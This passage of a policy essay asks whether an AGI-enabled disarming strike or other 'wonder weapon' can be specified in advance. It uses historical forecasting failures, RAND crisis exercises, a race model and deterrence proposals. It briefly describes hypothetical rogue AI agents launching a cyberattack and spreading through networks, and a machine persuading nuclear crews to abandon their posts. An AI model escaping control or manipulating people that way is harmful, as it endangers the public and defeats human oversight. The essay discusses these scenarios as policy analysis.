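This problem would be unusually severe for a wonder weapon because its whole purpose is to overcome an opponent. It was much smaller for the first atomic bombs, because a city can't move or disguise itself in time. Planners could learn most of what they needed to know about the bomb's effect from its explosive power. But the effect of a disarming strike depends on decoys, repairs and orders that the enemy may change after the attacker has finished its plan.

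### Secrets and missing discoveries

Other details are missing because governments keep them secret. The attacker and the defender each have only part of the information needed to specify a weapon, and outside analysts know little of either part.

Secrecy can also mislead the governments that keep the secrets. Britain held back Window, foil strips that confused radar, for more than a year, largely because it feared that Germany would copy it. Germany had already developed the same foil and was holding it back for the same reason.

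Spies can uncover secrets, but not discoveries that nobody has made. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which aircraft destroy cities with "atomic bombs". Wells predicted the effect and even the name, but he imagined a radioactive material that went on exploding for weeks, in bombs that airmen dropped by hand.

He could hardly have done better. James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in December 1938. By March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. Their estimate was far too low, but they knew the mechanism, so other physicists could measure the quantities they had guessed and correct the estimate.

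AGI might shorten the time between an idea for a weapon and the discovery it depends on, but that would not help anyone specify the weapon beforehand. Someone has probably already partly made any discovery that is easy to predict, so the ones still missing are probably hard to predict.

### Fearon's Calvinball objection

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares much of the debate to Calvinball, a game from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. In his example, another player proposes that AGI could build a perfect missile shield. Fearon answers that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the shielded country, perhaps hidden in shipments of drugs. He replies only "That would really be something" to the other player's further claim that AGI would detect all the smuggling.

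Fearon objects that anyone allowed to assume AGI has every power physics permits can always win the next exchange. On that assumption, there are infinitely many terrible threats and no way to protect against them. He argues that the only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because no one could safely trust even their own government with godlike powers.

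The objection works well against people who justify a particular policy by assuming that AGI can do anything. That assumption offers no way to compare the effects of a two-year lead, a treaty and a bombing campaign, so it gives no reason to pursue the lead over the other two. Fearon also calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition.

A claim can be true even if it is useless for planning. Someone who warned in 1914 of bombs that could destroy a city could not have explained well how they would work, so governments could have done little with the warning even though it was correct.

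### What past forecasts got wrong

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus and knew as much about it as anyone alive. In September 1933 he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because very few of the particles that experimenters fired at atoms hit a nucleus, so the process used far more energy than it released.

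Rutherford was right about the process he knew, but he wrongly assumed that there was no other. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of one. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, those two could hit other nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself. He didn't know which element would do this until the discovery of fission five years later. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, less than 12 years after Rutherford's speech.

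British officials made a different mistake about the V-2, Germany's long-range rocket. By the summer of 1943 they had agents' reports and aerial photographs of a large rocket at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, suspected a hoax meant to distract from something else. British rocket engineers worked with solid fuel, and some estimated that a rocket able to reach London would have to weigh 60 tons or more. The Germans used liquid fuel, and the V-2 weighed about 13 tons.

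Sceptics dismissed the evidence that the V-2 was real, but R. V. Jones, a young intelligence scientist, correctly believed it. The first V-2s hit London in September 1944. More than 1,000 reached England and killed about 2,700 people. Nazi propaganda had promised a decisive weapon, but the V-2 didn't change the course of the war.

President Reagan's missile shield failed in the opposite way. On 23 March 1983 he asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and left them to work out how. They proposed lasers in orbit, X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, and later thousands of small interceptors. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons would work against missiles. By 1993, when the Clinton administration reorganised the programme,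 the United States had spent about $30 billion without deploying a shield.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often sceptics are right, because people remember Rutherford's remark for being so wrong and forget the many dismissals that were correct. The differences between the cases are more useful. Rutherford's critics needed one discovery about nature, which no enemy could undo, whereas the shield had to work almost perfectly against an opponent that could add missiles and decoys.

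A disarming strike has more in common with the shield, because it has to succeed against nearly every weapon of an opponent that is trying to make it fail. An unexpected discovery could still make one of its steps much easier, as fission did for the bomb, so the comparison is a reason for doubt but doesn't settle the matter. Unlike the officials who argued about the V-2, today's forecasters also have no photographs of the weapon.

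### Ruling things out and listing requirements

Fearon suggests starting with what a superintelligence could not do. For example, it couldn't travel faster than light, or find a voting system that meets a certain set of modest fairness conditions, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no system can. It would also face limits on computation and prediction. Such limits are reliable but loose, as Fearon admits, and none of them rules out a better submarine sensor, for instance.

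Limits rooted in science and engineering are useful to a defender choosing what to rely on. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a paper by RAND researchers, takes this approach to a different problem, controlling a superintelligence. It doesn't promise a perfect defence, but argues that such limits could help people build security that would challenge even the most capable AI. For a nuclear force, this approach would favour printed random codes over software that merely has no known flaws.

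An analyst can also list what a weapon would have to achieve without knowing how it would work. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, set three conditions for a missile shield. It had to work, it had to survive an attack, and expanding it had to cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome it. Engineers could apply these conditions to a laser, an interceptor or a design not yet invented.

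Pimpale's list of requirements for a disarming strike works in a similar way. His forecast relies on known technologies, so it is much easier to criticise than a warning about unknown inventions. A critic can check the number of interceptors or the price of a satellite.

A list can still miss a path its author never considered. Pimpale assumes an attacker has to deal with the enemy's submarines, launchers and silos. A machine that persuaded the crews to abandon their posts, however unlikely that may be, would not have to do anything on his list.

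### Warning signs

In January 2026, members of Congress met researchers to discuss AGI and national security. They considered which signs might show that AI is becoming more general and autonomous, and which "no-regrets" actions the government could take to prepare (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

The Modern War Institute essay describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Even with this clear sign, some senior American officials didn't want to believe that their monopoly was over until they had seen more evidence. The essay argues that the first superintelligence is unlikely to produce such a sign, and that people may recognise it only gradually.

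Even hardware that nobody fully understands can give some warning. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a huge alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. An engineer could still recognise metal pipes and superconducting cables, and infer that the machine carried fluid and electric power. Analysts might likewise notice a rival launching thousands of satellites, even if they didn't know the full plan.

### Rehearsing the decisions

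RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises focus on how officials would respond to AGI rather than how it would work. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through rules made beforehand. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they use the exercises to rehearse them.

Each exercise lasts two hours. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and 10 to 16 people play senior officials who advise the president. In one scenario, which RAND ran four times with different players, the United States suffers a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through networks around the world.

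The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought the government lacked the means to respond to such an attack. They asked for faster analysis of AI systems, backup communications for critical infrastructure, and a plan written before the crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another scenario. The players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Players who believed that being first would bring a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, including steps that could destabilise the relationship with China. The players' advice also depended on how they defined AGI.

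These exercises show which missing facts would matter most in a crisis, but not whether a wonder weapon is possible, because the designers decide what the technology can do. In the second scenario, players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave its owner a durable advantage. They would have had to decide without that judgment, and the most aggressive advice came from the people who assumed AGI did give such an advantage.

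*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) recommends planning for the worst outcome because nobody can know AI's exact path. A rival that watches the preparations may mistake this planning for a prediction.

### Why the vagueness matters already

In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The aircraft actually had ordinary jet engines. Supporters of an American nuclear bomber used the report to ask for more money, and the project continued until President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion.

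Better intelligence could eventually disprove the story about the bomber because everyone knew roughly what to look for. If a weapon has no known mechanism, spies don't know what to look for, so finding nothing proves little. A government that already fears such a weapon may even take the lack of evidence as a sign of good secrecy.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. He worries most about preventive attack, in which a state strikes because it expects its position to get worse. It might bomb data centres, sabotage power supplies or assassinate researchers. A state that already had AGI might also attack, to stop others from catching up.

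Mueller doesn't think such an attack is inevitable. Leaders usually avoid wars in which they expect heavy losses, and China might prefer to copy American advances and use them better. He sees three ways to discourage an attack: protect the targets, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive to the rival. Threatening retaliation does little to deter small acts of sabotage that the attacker can deny. Sharing technology might reassure a rival, but it could also make the rival stronger.

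A simple calculation shows how much can depend on the imagined prize. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which deploying AGI may cause a catastrophe that harms both sides. In a stripped-down version, one of two states is certain to deploy AGI. The chance of catastrophe is *p* and its cost to each state is *D*. If all goes well, the first state gains *V* and the second gains *S*. Their expected results are:

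First: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*

Second: (1 − *p*)*S* − *pD*

The benefit of being first rather than second is (1 − *p*)(*V* − *S*), where *p* is the probability of catastrophe and *V* and *S* are the values of first and second place if there is no catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe, *D*, doesn't affect this benefit, because each state suffers it whoever wins. If *p* is 20 percent, *V* is 100 and *S* is 0, the benefit is 80, whether *D* is 100 or 10,000. If *S* is 90 instead, the benefit is only 8.

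Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing because the winner would dominate its rival militarily and economically. So the pressure to race comes largely from the value of a weapon that nobody can specify. Tan's result also depends on assuming that someone will deploy AGI anyway. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose whether to race at all, and can settle into cooperation if they think the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

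Public claims about AGI could therefore be dangerous even if they were wrong. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, but he notes that companies have strong incentives to oversell it to attract investment. The Modern War Institute essay similarly suggests that American officials tone down talk of AI "Wunderwaffen". Such restraint is hard to combine with Mitre's advice to look for pathways to a wonder weapon, since a rival that learned of the search might conclude that the United States had found one.

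Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks instability comes mainly from the period before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but can't judge one another's progress. In her chapter of the same collection, she compares that period to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster move to AGI could be safer if governments could track it through published test results, computing power and energy use. Once AGI existed, it might also help rivals foresee how a crisis would escalate.

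Kreps's argument is stronger for AGI itself than for the weapons it might produce. A public test can show that a rival's system excels at programming without showing what the system has found in a secret network. The arrival of AGI could even increase this uncertainty, because a rival would then know that the AGI existed but not what it had invented. Kreps acknowledges that a state may lose out if it reveals its progress while others hide theirs. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in another chapter that racing leads developers to cut corners on safety.

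Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, is meant to work whatever course AI takes. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. They draw on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Missile submarines show how this can work, because being hard to find protects them from many weapons their builders never imagined.

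The cost of protection is harder to judge. Mueller's earlier chapter points out that a state pays for most protection in advance, and that an attacker can then choose a target that remains unprotected. Without a specification of the weapon, a government can't calculate how much protection is enough. It can start with measures that are already worth having against existing weapons, such as backup communications and better ways to trace a cyberattack to its source.
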